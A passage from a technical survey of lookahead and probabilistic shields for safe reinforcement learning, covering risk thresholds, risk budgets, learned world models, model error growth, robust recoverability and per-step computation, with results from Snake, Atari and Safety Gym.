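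For comparison, the offline shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* took about 6 hours to compute for a horizon of 10 on a map of similar size. That figure covers the work for every state, done once, while the online shield's figure covers the small part of that work it repeats at every junction. An offline shield with a horizon close to 30 would take days, because thousands of decision states would each need more than 10 seconds.

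In the first learning experiment, the shield had a horizon of 15. The shielded agent lost no games to collisions during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

This comparison is biased in favor of the shield because the agent's only input was the distance to the next apple. Without a shield, the agent had no information about the other snake and little chance of learning to avoid it.

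The later experiments are more informative because the agents were neural networks that received the map and the positions of both snakes. One agent earned most of its reward from apples and kept its distance from the opponent. A second, "reckless" agent earned far more for winning than for apples, which encouraged it to cut off the other snake.

Könighofer and colleagues also tried informed shields, which give the agent a reward of −100 for each action they block. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the reckless agent won after each kind of training. The shield in the last column had an absolute threshold of 1%.

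| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 50% | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained with a shield performed worse when they had to act without one. The penalties reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learns less from a penalty for an action that *could* later lead to a collision than from the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also matter, since an action with a 2% risk receives the same penalty as one that is certain to kill the agent.

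With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well. The range from 906 to 925 is small enough to be chance. They never lost through a collision, only when the opponent ate its apples first.

A strict shield can contribute to such defeats. During training, the apple-eating agent earned slightly less with an informed shield at 1% than at 50%, because the stricter shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent more time.

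### Small risks add up

A 1% threshold doesn't prevent collisions in general, even though none occurred in Snake. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a violation. The chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After 500 decisions, it is over 99%. To keep the total risk over 100 decisions at 1%, each decision could carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

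This calculation treats the risks as independent and non-overlapping, so that each decision brings a new chance of an accident. But the risks that a lookahead shield computes often overlap. Suppose a robot has to cross an icy patch where it has a 1% chance of falling. With a horizon of 10, the shield computes a 1% risk in ten checks in a row as the robot approaches. All ten refer to the same possible fall, so the total risk is 1%, not 10%.

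Risks can add up even when horizons overlap. The shield calculates an action's risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterward. Suppose every junction offers a shortcut with a 1% chance of a fall and a detour with none. At each junction, the shield calculates a 1% risk for the shortcut, whatever the horizon, because it treats the agent as taking the detour at every later junction. An agent that takes 100 shortcuts has a 63% chance of falling, although each shortcut passed a 1% threshold.

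If some action passes the absolute threshold at every decision, and each decision covers one step, the risk can't get any worse than this. The risk within $H$ steps includes the risk of the next step, so an allowed action has at most a probability of $\lambda$ of causing an immediate violation. The agent therefore stays safe for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\lambda)^n,$$

whether or not the risks are independent. However, if the agent enters a dead end that the lookahead can't see, the shield may later have to fall back on an action that is certain to end in a violation. The bound then no longer applies. The relative threshold doesn't provide such a bound at all, since it always allows the safest action, however dangerous that is.

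### Why the shield has to remember

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with two choices in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their example amounts to a robot choosing twice between a safe detour and a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The robot then has to cross a final stretch with another 10% chance of a crash. The crash risk for the whole run must not exceed 20%.

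| First choice | Second choice | Risk of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | 10% |
| Shortcut | Detour | 19% |
| Detour | Shortcut | 19% |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 27.1% |

The robot can take one shortcut without exceeding the acceptable risk, but not both. At either choice, the shortcut has a risk of 19% if the robot acts safely afterwards. An absolute threshold of 20% therefore allows both shortcuts, and so does a relative one with $\delta=0.5$. A longer lookahead doesn't help, because these risks are already calculated to the end of the run. Instead, the shield's decision about the second shortcut has to depend on whether the robot took the first.

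The simplest solution is to divide the permitted risk among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step $t$ its own risk budget $\varepsilon_t$ and proves that if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon,$$

the shielded agent stays safe with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof requires a safe policy that could itself keep the risk within $\varepsilon$ from every starting state. It relies on the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their chances. This is true even if the events depend on each other.

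For a run without a fixed end, the budgets have to shrink towards zero. For example, the first step could get half of the total, the second a quarter, and so on. The eleventh step would then get less than 1/2000 of the total. A fixed schedule also wastes any budget the agent doesn't use.

### Carrying a risk budget through the run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) let the agent decide where to spend its risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they add a budget $q$ to the state, which starts at the risk permitted for the whole run. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget $q'(s')$ for every state that could follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

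$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. For an unsafe state it is 1. The agent can thus distribute its budget among the possible outcomes, but it can't increase the average or leave any outcome with less than the safest strategy would need. (It may also choose between actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average over these actions.)

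In the example with two shortcuts, the robot starts with a budget of 20%. If it takes the first shortcut, it crashes with a probability of 10%, and this outcome needs a budget of 1. For the other 90%, the budget can therefore be at most

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.1 \times 1}{0.9} \approx 0.11.$$

The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The detour needs only 0.1. If the robot takes the detour first, it still has its full budget of 0.2 at the second choice, and the shield allows the shortcut.

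The guarantee follows from the first condition. The average budget never rises above its starting value $p$. Every run that has ended in a violation has a budget of 1, so if more than a fraction $p$ of runs had ended that way, the average would be above $p$. This argument works for runs of any length, and the risks need not be independent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six small environments with permitted risks from 0.1% to 5%. The largest, a version of Pac-Man, had over 100,000 states even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. The shielded agents kept within the permitted risk throughout training. They learned a little more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route led through lava. Agents trained with two common methods that teach a safety constraint without a shield seemed to learn the constraint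 but didn't achieve the best reward in every task.

### What no shield can do

A global shield for a deterministic or worst-case setting keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in general if the permitted risk lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses an example like this one. A coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right bay. Each bay has a safe exit and a dangerous one that always leads to a crash, and the permitted risk is 50%. A robot whose policy is to take the dangerous exit in only one of the bays, left or right, has a 50% chance of crashing, so it meets the limit. A robot whose policy is to take the dangerous exit in both bays always crashes.

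Suppose the robot is in the left bay and heads for the dangerous exit. The shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the right bay. If the shield blocks the exit, it may interfere with a robot that meets the limit. If it allows the dangerous exit in both bays, some robots will always crash.

The budget method avoids this problem by requiring more information from the agent. Before the coin toss, the robot has to divide its budget between the two bays, which commits it to taking the risk in one, in neither or partly in both. The drawback is that the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions. An ordinary agent chooses only actions, so its shield has to assume what the agent would have done in the other bay.

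One of Heck and colleagues' shields assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible on all other paths. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the permitted limit. Another assumes that the agent would have been as dangerous as possible. This shield does guarantee that limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield that permits only the safest actions.

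They also build shields that fall between these extremes. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and add one choice at a time, together with the history that leads to it. After each addition, they compute the risk of the most dangerous agent the shield would now allow and undo the addition if this risk is too high. The resulting shield is safe and much more permissive, but it can require recording a large number of choices.

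Such a shield can learn while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it could add choices during a run, it would allow the dangerous exit in whichever bay the robot was in. Each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would always crash.

### The global information behind a whole-run bound

All these methods need information that a bounded lookahead doesn't provide. The budget method must analyse every state the agent might reach in any number of steps to calculate $\beta$. The shields by Heck and colleagues need the lowest achievable risk in each state, and the most cautious one also needs the highest.

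A long lookahead cannot replace $\beta$. The recursion for $v_k$ is the standard way to approximate the lowest achievable risk over an infinite future, but it approaches this value from below, because stopping after $H$ rounds leaves out every later violation. The budget method needs an upper bound, since an underestimate could give the agent a budget that no strategy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which calculates both lower and upper bounds.

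If the transition probabilities are unknown, the bound must also account for uncertainty about them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to find a range for each probability, then calculate the budget using the worst values in those ranges. With high confidence, the risk in the real environment then stays within the permitted limit. In their experiments, shields that relied on single estimates sometimes exceeded that limit.

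Allowing for an uncertain model doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole run. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also uses worst-case probabilities, for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. But its shield's decision on each action is based only on the risk from the current state onward, leaving out past risk "for tractability purposes". With a 20% limit, such a rule would still allow both shortcuts.

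*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model because it uses a learned safety critic in place of $\beta$. The method limits the expected total of future safety costs, with later costs counting for less. How well the limit holds depends on the accuracy of the critic.

A terminal safe set can provide the missing upper bound on risk for a short lookahead. The shield runs the same recursion but assigns a risk of 0 to frontier states in the terminal safe set and 1 to all others. This can't underestimate the risk, because the agent can stay safe forever from the terminal safe set and no other state's risk can exceed 1. The table compares both ways of treating the frontier for the vehicle at (3, 1), with "stopped without crashing" as the terminal safe set.

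| Action | $H=2$ | $H=3$ | $H=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 to 1% | 0 to 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Keep speed | 0 to 10% | 0 to 1% | 0.1% |
| Accelerate | 10% to 100% | 19% | 19% |

The lower figure counts every safe frontier state as harmless, and the upper figure counts every frontier state where the vehicle is still moving as a crash. With $H=4$ the two agree. The upper figures can also replace $\beta$ in the budget method. They never rise as the horizon grows, so if the shield repeats the calculation with the same horizon after each step, some action always fits the remaining budget. This could limit the risk of the agent's whole run without analysing the whole environment, though a short horizon would make the agent drive slowly.

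## Lookahead in a learned or inaccurate model

Even a shield that calculates risks correctly will get them wrong if the probabilities in its model are wrong. An agent that learns its model from experience gets these probabilities slightly wrong. Lookahead compounds the errors, because each simulated step starts from the predicted result of the one before.

### How small errors grow

Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within $\alpha$ of the true probability under the agent's policy. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.) It is then possible to pair simulated steps with real ones so that both lead to the same next state with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If this happens $n$ times in a row, the simulated path and the real path are identical. The model's probability of a violation within $n$ steps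 can therefore be wrong by at most

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n \le n\alpha.$$

| Error per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 26.0% | 63.4% |

The error can come close to this limit. Suppose a walking robot has a 0.2% chance of falling at each step, but its model predicts 1.2%. The shield allows an action if the predicted risk is at most 10%.

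| Horizon | True risk | Predicted risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 5.9% | allowed |
| 15 | 3.0% | 16.6% | blocked |
| 30 | 5.8% | 30.4% | blocked |

The true risk is below 10% in every row, so only the shortest horizon leads to the right decision. If the true chance is instead 1.2% and the model's is 0.2%, the mistake is dangerous, because the shield with a horizon of 30 predicts a risk of 5.8% and lets the robot run a risk of 30.4%. A longer horizon gives a better picture of the future when the model is exact, but when the model is inaccurate, it also lets errors accumulate over more steps.

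If the model predicts positions and speeds instead of probabilities, the growth of the error depends on the dynamics. Suppose each prediction is off by up to $e$, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by $L$ at each step. After $n$ steps the error can reach

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

The lean of the balanced stick from the discussion of terminal safe sets doubles at each step, so $L=2$. An error of 0.001 per step can grow to 1.023 after 10 steps, and a lean of more than 1 makes a fall unavoidable. But if the linear controller is steering, the lean halves at each step and the error never exceeds 0.002. The same model can thus be useless for predicting one policy and very accurate for another, which favours backup policies that keep correcting deviations.

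### Searching in a world model

An agent that learns from camera images can't easily list the states of its environment. It can instead learn a world model, which compresses what the agent has observed into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state will change. The Dreamer family of agents trains its policies almost entirely on experience simulated by such a model.

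*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced latent shielding, which uses the same model for safety. Latent shielding adds a neural network that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety specification. The network learns from labels that the agent receives in the real environment.

At each decision, the shield simulates several futures that start with the agent's chosen action and then follow the agent's policy with a little noise added. If more than 15% of them contain a violation, the shield tests other actions until one passes. If none passes, the agent takes a random action. This shield simulates futures the agent is likely to cause, whereas the emulator-based Atari shield may have to try every sequence of actions.

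The number of simulated futures was only 10 or 20. With 20, an action with a 30% risk still passes by chance about 11% of the time, even if the model is perfect.

If a shield's untrained network happens to label every state as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the network never gets the data it needs to improve. The researchers therefore began training without the shield and switched it on later. In the first 100 episodes of one task, this consistently gave higher rewards than shielding from the start. Delaying the shield also means that the agent has to violate the specification before the shield can learn to prevent violations.

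The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the agent saw images of a grid and had to reach targets without entering red squares. In the second, it drove a car as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, and at each step the car had a 10% or 50% chance of repeating its previous action instead of taking the new one. The lookahead was 2 steps in the grid task and 6 in the car task. The table gives average violations over five trained agents and includes, for comparison, a shield that searched in the real simulator.

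| Task | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed grid | in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Changing grids | per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Changing grids | in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, 10% repeats | per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, 10% repeats | in training | 90 | 58 | 24 |
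| Cliff, 50% repeats | per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Cliff, 50% repeats | in training | 158 | 92 | 80 |

In the grids, latent shielding cut violations after training by a factor of more than seven. It helped much less during training, when it cut violations in the changing grids by only 8%. The simulator shield prevented all violations in that setting, so the remaining ones come from the learned model and the late start, not the short horizon.

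The agent with the simulator shield earned less in the grids, though, and its world model predicted future images less well. The researchers suggest that unsafe states were hard to represent because the agent had never been in one. Any shield with a learned model has this problem, because the better the shield works, the less data the model gets about the states that matter most for safety.

Latent shielding does not guarantee safety in the real environment, as the paper acknowledges. Even in the learned model, the check only estimates safety from a few samples.

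### Using a critic to see further

Approximate model-based shielding, by Goodall and Belardinelli, extends latent shielding with a safety critic. Longer simulations would accumulate more error, so the shield simulates only 15 steps and relies on the critic for the rest. Each violation has a cost $C$, which the shield discounts by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so a later violation costs less. The check works as follows:

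1. The shield simulates 512 futures in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its policy.
2. For each future, it adds up the predicted costs and the critic's estimate of the cost after the last simulated step.
3. It counts the future as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29}C$, the cost of a violation at step 30.
4. If at least 99% of the futures count as safe, it allows the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over.

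The backup policy is another neural network, which learns in the world model to keep the cost low. A designer who already has a good backup policy, such as braking, can use that instead.

The critic treats a violation as the end of the run, so the cost of a future can't exceed $C$. Without this rule, two violations well beyond step 30 could together cost more than one at step 30, and the shield would reject a future that stays safe for the required time.

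The third step works if the critic is accurate and what happens after the last simulated step is certain. It can fail badly if the outcome is random, because the critic estimates an average cost. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses $C=10$ and $\gamma=0.997$, which puts the limit at about 9.17. Suppose every simulated future ends with the robot about to take a step that has a 50% chance of a fall. The critic correctly estimates the cost at about 5, which is below the limit, so the shield counts all 512 futures as safe. A 90% chance of a fall would also pass. A critic that estimated the probability of a violation would avoid this error, because the shield could count a future with a 50% chance of a fall as half safe.

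The shield also trains two critics and uses the lower of their cost estimates. This is meant to prevent overestimates, which would make the shield too restrictive. But it also makes the shield more likely to underestimate a danger, which is the more serious mistake for a safety check.

### How many futures are enough

Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the designer will tolerate in the estimated share of safe futures, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a larger error. If the model is exact, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, shows that it is enough to simulate

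$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. For $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 328. The number doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the length of the futures.

To make sure the agent stays safe with a probability of at least 90%, the shield requires an estimate of at least 90% + 9% = 99%, so at most 5 of the 512 futures may contain a violation. In the first version of the method, Goodall and Belardinelli also mention subtracting the 9% instead. This would rarely block actions that meet the 90% requirement, but it would allow some that don't.

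If the model is learned, part of the permitted error has to cover the difference between the model and reality. Goodall and Belardinelli give half of $\varepsilon$ to each source of error, which raises the number of futures to

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

or 1,309 with the same values. The experiments used 512, for which this formula guarantees the result with a confidence of only about 75% instead of 99%.

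The model must also be accurate enough at each step. The 2023 paper requires $\alpha \le \varepsilon/n$, but this is too weak by a factor of two. As shown above, the error over $n$ steps can be almost $n\alpha$, which would use up nearly all of $\varepsilon$ and leave nothing for the sampling error. The correct requirement is

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2n}.$$

The 2024 paper measures the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which suits continuous states better. It requires a divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, and this does imply the correct limit.

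For 30 steps and $\varepsilon=0.09$, the theorem assumes that the model's error is at most 0.15% per step in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how often an agent must try each action in a state to be confident that its model is this accurate. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, their formula gives about 57 million tries per action for $\delta=0.01$. A more careful calculation would lower this number, but their Atari agents trained for only 10 million steps in total.

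No comparable formula exists for a neural world model that learns from images. Training reduces the model's average error in the states the agent has visited, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the bound may be necessary only in states relevant to safety. However, an agent with a good shield seldom visits the most dangerous of these states, so the model gets little training on them.

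Simulating more futures doesn't correct errors in the model. If the model doesn't include the fact that a floor is slippery, the robot will appear safe in all of a million simulated futures. The guarantee applies to the learned model, and it extends to the real environment only if the model meets a condition that the experiments didn't test. It also covers only the accuracy of the shield's risk estimate for the agent's policy. If an action fails, the outcome depends on how well the backup policy has learned its task.

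### Results in Atari games and continuous control

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games with sticky actions, using safety labels from the emulator-based study. Unlike the emulator-based shield, theirs was fast enough to use throughout training. The table compares the Dreamer agent with and without the shield over 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
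|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The reduction ranges from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for those in Double Dunk and Kung-Fu Master. The shield didn't noticeably reduce the score in any game, probably because violations such as losing a life also tend to lose points.

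The choice of agent can matter as much as the shield. In Enduro, an unshielded Rainbow agent had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded Dreamer agent.

In the 2024 study, Goodall and Belardinelli moved to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot has to find a series of goals from camera images while avoiding hazardous areas. Safety and reward conflict here because the shortest route often crosses a hazard.

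The original method gave very uneven results in these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the agent repeatedly headed for the hazard and the backup policy braked each time. They therefore penalised the agent during training for the future cost that a critic predicted.

They compared this version with an unshielded Dreamer agent that used an adaptive penalty, which grows while the agent's expected cost is above a limit. The table gives averages over five training runs.

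| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, adaptive penalty | Return, shield | Return, adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, easier course | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded agents had between 43% and 63% fewer violations than the unshielded agent but also earned less reward. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the shield, because the adaptive penalty allowed a small expected cost instead of aiming for zero, which gave the unshielded agent a more lenient goal. Even the best shielded result was almost one violation per 100 frames.

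When Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on the first task from 1 million to 10 million frames, the version with the simple penalty became less stable, and its return ended at 16.6. The version that reduces the training reward when an action is less safe than the backup policy's usual choice ended at 19.5, and the version that reduces it when a simulated future contains a violation ended at 18.7.

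### Safety critics and terminal safe sets

A lookahead can use either a safety critic or a terminal safe set to assess the future after the last simulated step. The critic is far easier to obtain because it doesn't require a designer who understands the dynamics. It can also take a camera image as input and give an estimate for any state, whereas a shield with a terminal safe set must treat every state outside the set as a failure, even if most of them are harmless.

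A critic's estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a robot has explored many corridors, all of them safe, and comes to one that ends in an open stairwell beyond its lookahead. The critic may well predict a low cost, because corridors have been harmless so far. A shield with the terminal set "stopped" needs no information about the stairwell, because it lets the robot enter the corridor only at a speed from which it can stop within the part covered by the lookahead.

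The critic also doesn't provide recursive feasibility, because a low estimate doesn't include a backup plan that the shield could extend at the next decision. The estimate may be much higher at the next step, and every action may then fail the shield's check.

### Keeping a backup policy when the model is uncertain

A terminal safe set also loses its guarantee if the model is wrong. But if the model's error has a firm limit, the shield can allow for it in advance.

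Suppose the prediction for the balanced stick may be off by up to $w$ at each step. The terminal safe set contained all leans up to 2/3. The linear controller halves the lean, so the next lean is at most $1/3 + w$, and the set remains valid as long as $w \le 1/3$. Outside the set, the recovery policy pushes as hard as it can, and the shield now assumes the worst error at every step. With $H=3$, the recoverable states are those with

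$$|x| \le 0.917 - 0.75w.$$

The limit is 0.902 for $w=0.02$ and 0.842 for $w=0.1$. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is recoverable. The proof for the exact model still works with this change, so the real stick stays up forever, provided that $w$ bounds the error. The change gives the agent slightly less freedom.

As with an exact model, a longer horizon never removes recoverable states. This holds even though the error grows with the horizon, because the terminal safe set remains valid regardless of the error.

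#### Disturbances with a known distribution

Disturbances such as gusts of wind often have no firm limit, or one so large that no state would be recoverable. Li and Bastani instead assume that the designer knows the average dynamics and the probability distribution of the disturbances. They call a state *ε-robustly recoverable* if, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the backup policy keeps the system safe for $T$ steps and brings it into the terminal safe set by the end.

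The shield can't calculate this probability exactly for a nonlinear system, so it simulates the backup policy many times with random disturbances. For each step, it draws a box around all the simulated deviations from the planned path, and these boxes form a tube. The state passes if the whole tube avoids unsafe states and its last box lies inside the terminal safe set. The tube can stay narrow because the backup policy keeps steering back towards the plan.

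The next run could still leave the tube. With $k$ state variables, each box has $2k$ sides. Consider a strip along each side of the range of possible outcomes that contains a share $\varepsilon/(2k)$ of the probability. If at least one simulated run lands in each strip, the box misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the outcomes. This happens with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if the number of runs is

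$$N \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

A cart-pole has four state variables, so 5,348 runs are enough for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$. Li and Bastani use a more general result that requires about 605,000. In either case the errors of the boxes add up, so a plan with 20 boxes could have a 20% chance of leaving the tube somewhere.

Li and Bastani prove that if the current state is robustly recoverable, the next one very probably is too. However, this probability is averaged over the next disturbance, so after an unusually strong gust, the backup policy may have little chance of recovering. They acknowledge that nothing could guarantee safety over an unlimited time under their assumptions, because at every step there is some chance of a disturbance too large to correct.

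Li and Bastani tested the shield on a cart-pole and on two kinds of robot moving among obstacles. It kept the system safe in every run, while the original model predictive shield did not. In the hardest task, a robot that had to steer like a car reached its goal about 20% less often than without a shield. They ran 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. If these count as 150 independent runs, the results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

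A simpler backup controller based on a linear approximation of the dynamics was equally safe, but it could recover the pole from fewer positions, so the shield intervened more often.

The theorem doesn't apply to these experiments. Calculating a new tube at every step was too slow, so Li and Bastani calculated one in advance from 1,500 runs with a fixed starting state and used it throughout. They also estimated the terminal safe set from long simulations instead of proving that the system stays in it. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee, so the perfect safety record is only a test result.

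#### Learning how uncertain the model is

If the disturbances are unknown, the shield has to estimate the model's error from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model suited to this because it gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The standard deviation is small near states the agent has visited and larger elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* combines a Gaussian process with a backup policy.

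The combination is attractive because it gives the agent more freedom as the model improves, whereas a latent shield gives it the most freedom at the start, when the model is worst. In the stick example, suppose the shield uses three standard deviations as the error limit $w$. While the model is still uncertain and $w$ is 0.1, the shield keeps the lean below 0.842. As the agent collects data, $w$ may fall to 0.02, and the shield then allows leans of up to 0.902.

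Errors can still exceed three standard deviations, though. If they are independent and normally distributed, each has a 0.27% chance of doing so, and about 24% of 100-step runs would contain at least one such error. A larger multiple makes this rarer but leaves the agent fewer allowed actions. The standard deviations also depend on an assumption about how smoothly the dynamics change from one state to the next. If a dry floor suddenly turns to ice, the model may predict a small standard deviation for the first icy step but make a large error, and the shield would then allow an action from which the backup policy can't recover.

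## Computation per step and the choice of horizon

Li and Bastani calculated their tube in advance because computing a new one at every step would have taken too long. Every lookahead shield has a similar time limit, since it must finish its check before the agent's next action is due. How far ahead it can look in that time depends mostly on what it simulates.

### What each kind of check costs

Take one simulated action as the unit of work. If the environment is deterministic and every state offers $n$ actions, an exhaustive search over $H$ steps covers $n^H$ action sequences. Sequences that begin alike share their first steps, so the shield needs to simulate those only once. The total is

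$$n + n^2 + \dots + n^H = \frac{n\,(n^H-1)}{n-1}.$$

With the 18 actions of an Atari game and $H=5$, this comes to 1,889,568 sequences and 2,000,718 simulated steps. The last of the five steps accounts for 94% of the computation. If each action has $b$ possible outcomes, $nb$ replaces $n$.

Merging sequences that lead to the same state, as in the local safety games, saves much of this work. The braking vehicle can be in at most $6(5k+1)$ states after $k$ steps, so with $H=10$ the shield simulates at most 4,215 actions instead of 88,572.

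Merging doesn't always prevent exponential growth. In Snake, the state includes the bends in each snake's body, which depend on its turns at earlier crossings. Könighofer and colleagues show that the number of states is at most proportional to

$$h \cdot l^{\,n_a + n_e},$$

where $l$ is the length of the snakes, and $n_a$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of crossings that the agent and its opponent can reach within $h$ steps. For snakes of length 10 with three crossings each, that is already a million times $h$. Every further opponent adds another such factor. The offline shield that they used for comparison avoided this growth by analysing one opponent at a time and combining the results. The drawback of separate analyses is that they can miss a trap that takes two opponents, such as one at each end of a corridor.

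A shield with a fixed backup policy needs far less computation, because it simulates the agent's action and then $H-1$ steps of one path. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) similarly uses at most $N_{\max}+1$ simulations of the dynamics per time step, where $N_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the recovery.

Gatekeeper searches for a switching time, which requires simulating several backup paths. These paths share the agent's own path, so checking $M$ switching times with $B$ backup steps each takes $M + MB$ steps. In the hallway test by Kim and colleagues, gatekeeper checked up to 100 switching times, each followed by 12 seconds of backup. If each simulation step covers 0.1 seconds, gatekeeper needs up to 12,100 steps, while model predictive shielding needs 121. On average, gatekeeper took only about eight times as long as model predictive shielding,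 because it starts with the latest switching time and stops at the first valid one.

| Check | Simulated steps, at most | Braking vehicle, $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every action sequence | $n(n^H-1)/(n-1)$ | 88,572 |
| Every state, with repeats merged | $n$ × number of states before the last step | 4,215 |
| One backup path | $H$ | 10 |
| 10 switching times, 9 backup steps each | $M(B+1)$ | 100 |

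When a shield samples futures from a world model, the number of simulated steps is the number of futures times their length. Approximate model-based shielding samples 512 futures of 15 steps each, or 7,680 steps in total, regardless of how many actions the agent has.

### Cheap on average, expensive at the worst moment

If the shield tests the agent's own choice first and finds it safe, it needs only $H$ steps instead of an exhaustive search. With 18 actions and $H=5$, if only one decision in 1,000 needs the full search, the average falls from about 2 million steps per decision to about 2,000. However, the full search still takes about 2 million steps, and it happens when the agent is in danger.

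Storing earlier results has a similar weakness, because it saves only about 6% of the work in the worst case. After the agent moves, the previous search already covers all but the last step of the new one, but that step is 94% of the work. The saving is much larger if many paths have already failed, because the shield doesn't need to extend those. Giacobbe and colleagues claim good performance in dangerous situations only for small bounds.

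Computing between decisions gives the shield more time but does not reduce the amount of computation. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their method where the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis. Some results will still be late, because the slowest analyses in Snake took several times as long as the average. If the agent has to decide in every state, the shield has almost no time between decisions, and the analysis is larger because the model branches at every step.

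Parallel simulation shortens the worst case, but only by a fixed factor. With 18 actions, looking one step further in the same time takes 18 times as many processors, and looking two steps further takes 324 times as many. Searching for a switching time benefits more, because the tests are independent and their number doesn't grow exponentially. In the hallway, running the tests in parallel made gatekeeper as fast as model predictive shielding. On the motorway, parallel testing only cut the time from 3.63 to 2.97 milliseconds, because the latest switching time always passed and even the sequential search could stop after one test.

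Gatekeeper can also skip searches. If it has found that the agent can safely continue for 6 seconds, it can count down that time over the next updates instead of searching again. The next full search takes as long as before.

### When the time runs out

A shield with a backup policy can treat a missed deadline as a failed check, as Bastani's does. After a failed check, Bastani's shield returns control to the agent as soon as a later check passes, whereas the system in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* follows the stored recovery and then applies the backup control forever.

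A plain lookahead shield can only wait, where that is harmless, or follow its last safe path and finish computing before the path ends.

The shield can also prepare for an interruption by searching with $H=1$, then $H=2$ and so on. If time runs out, it still has the result for the last horizon it finished, and the blocks from that search remain valid. With 18 actions, the four shorter searches add only about 6% to the computation needed for $H=5$. With a terminal safe set, an action that passes a shorter check would also pass the longer one, so the shield can stop at the first success.

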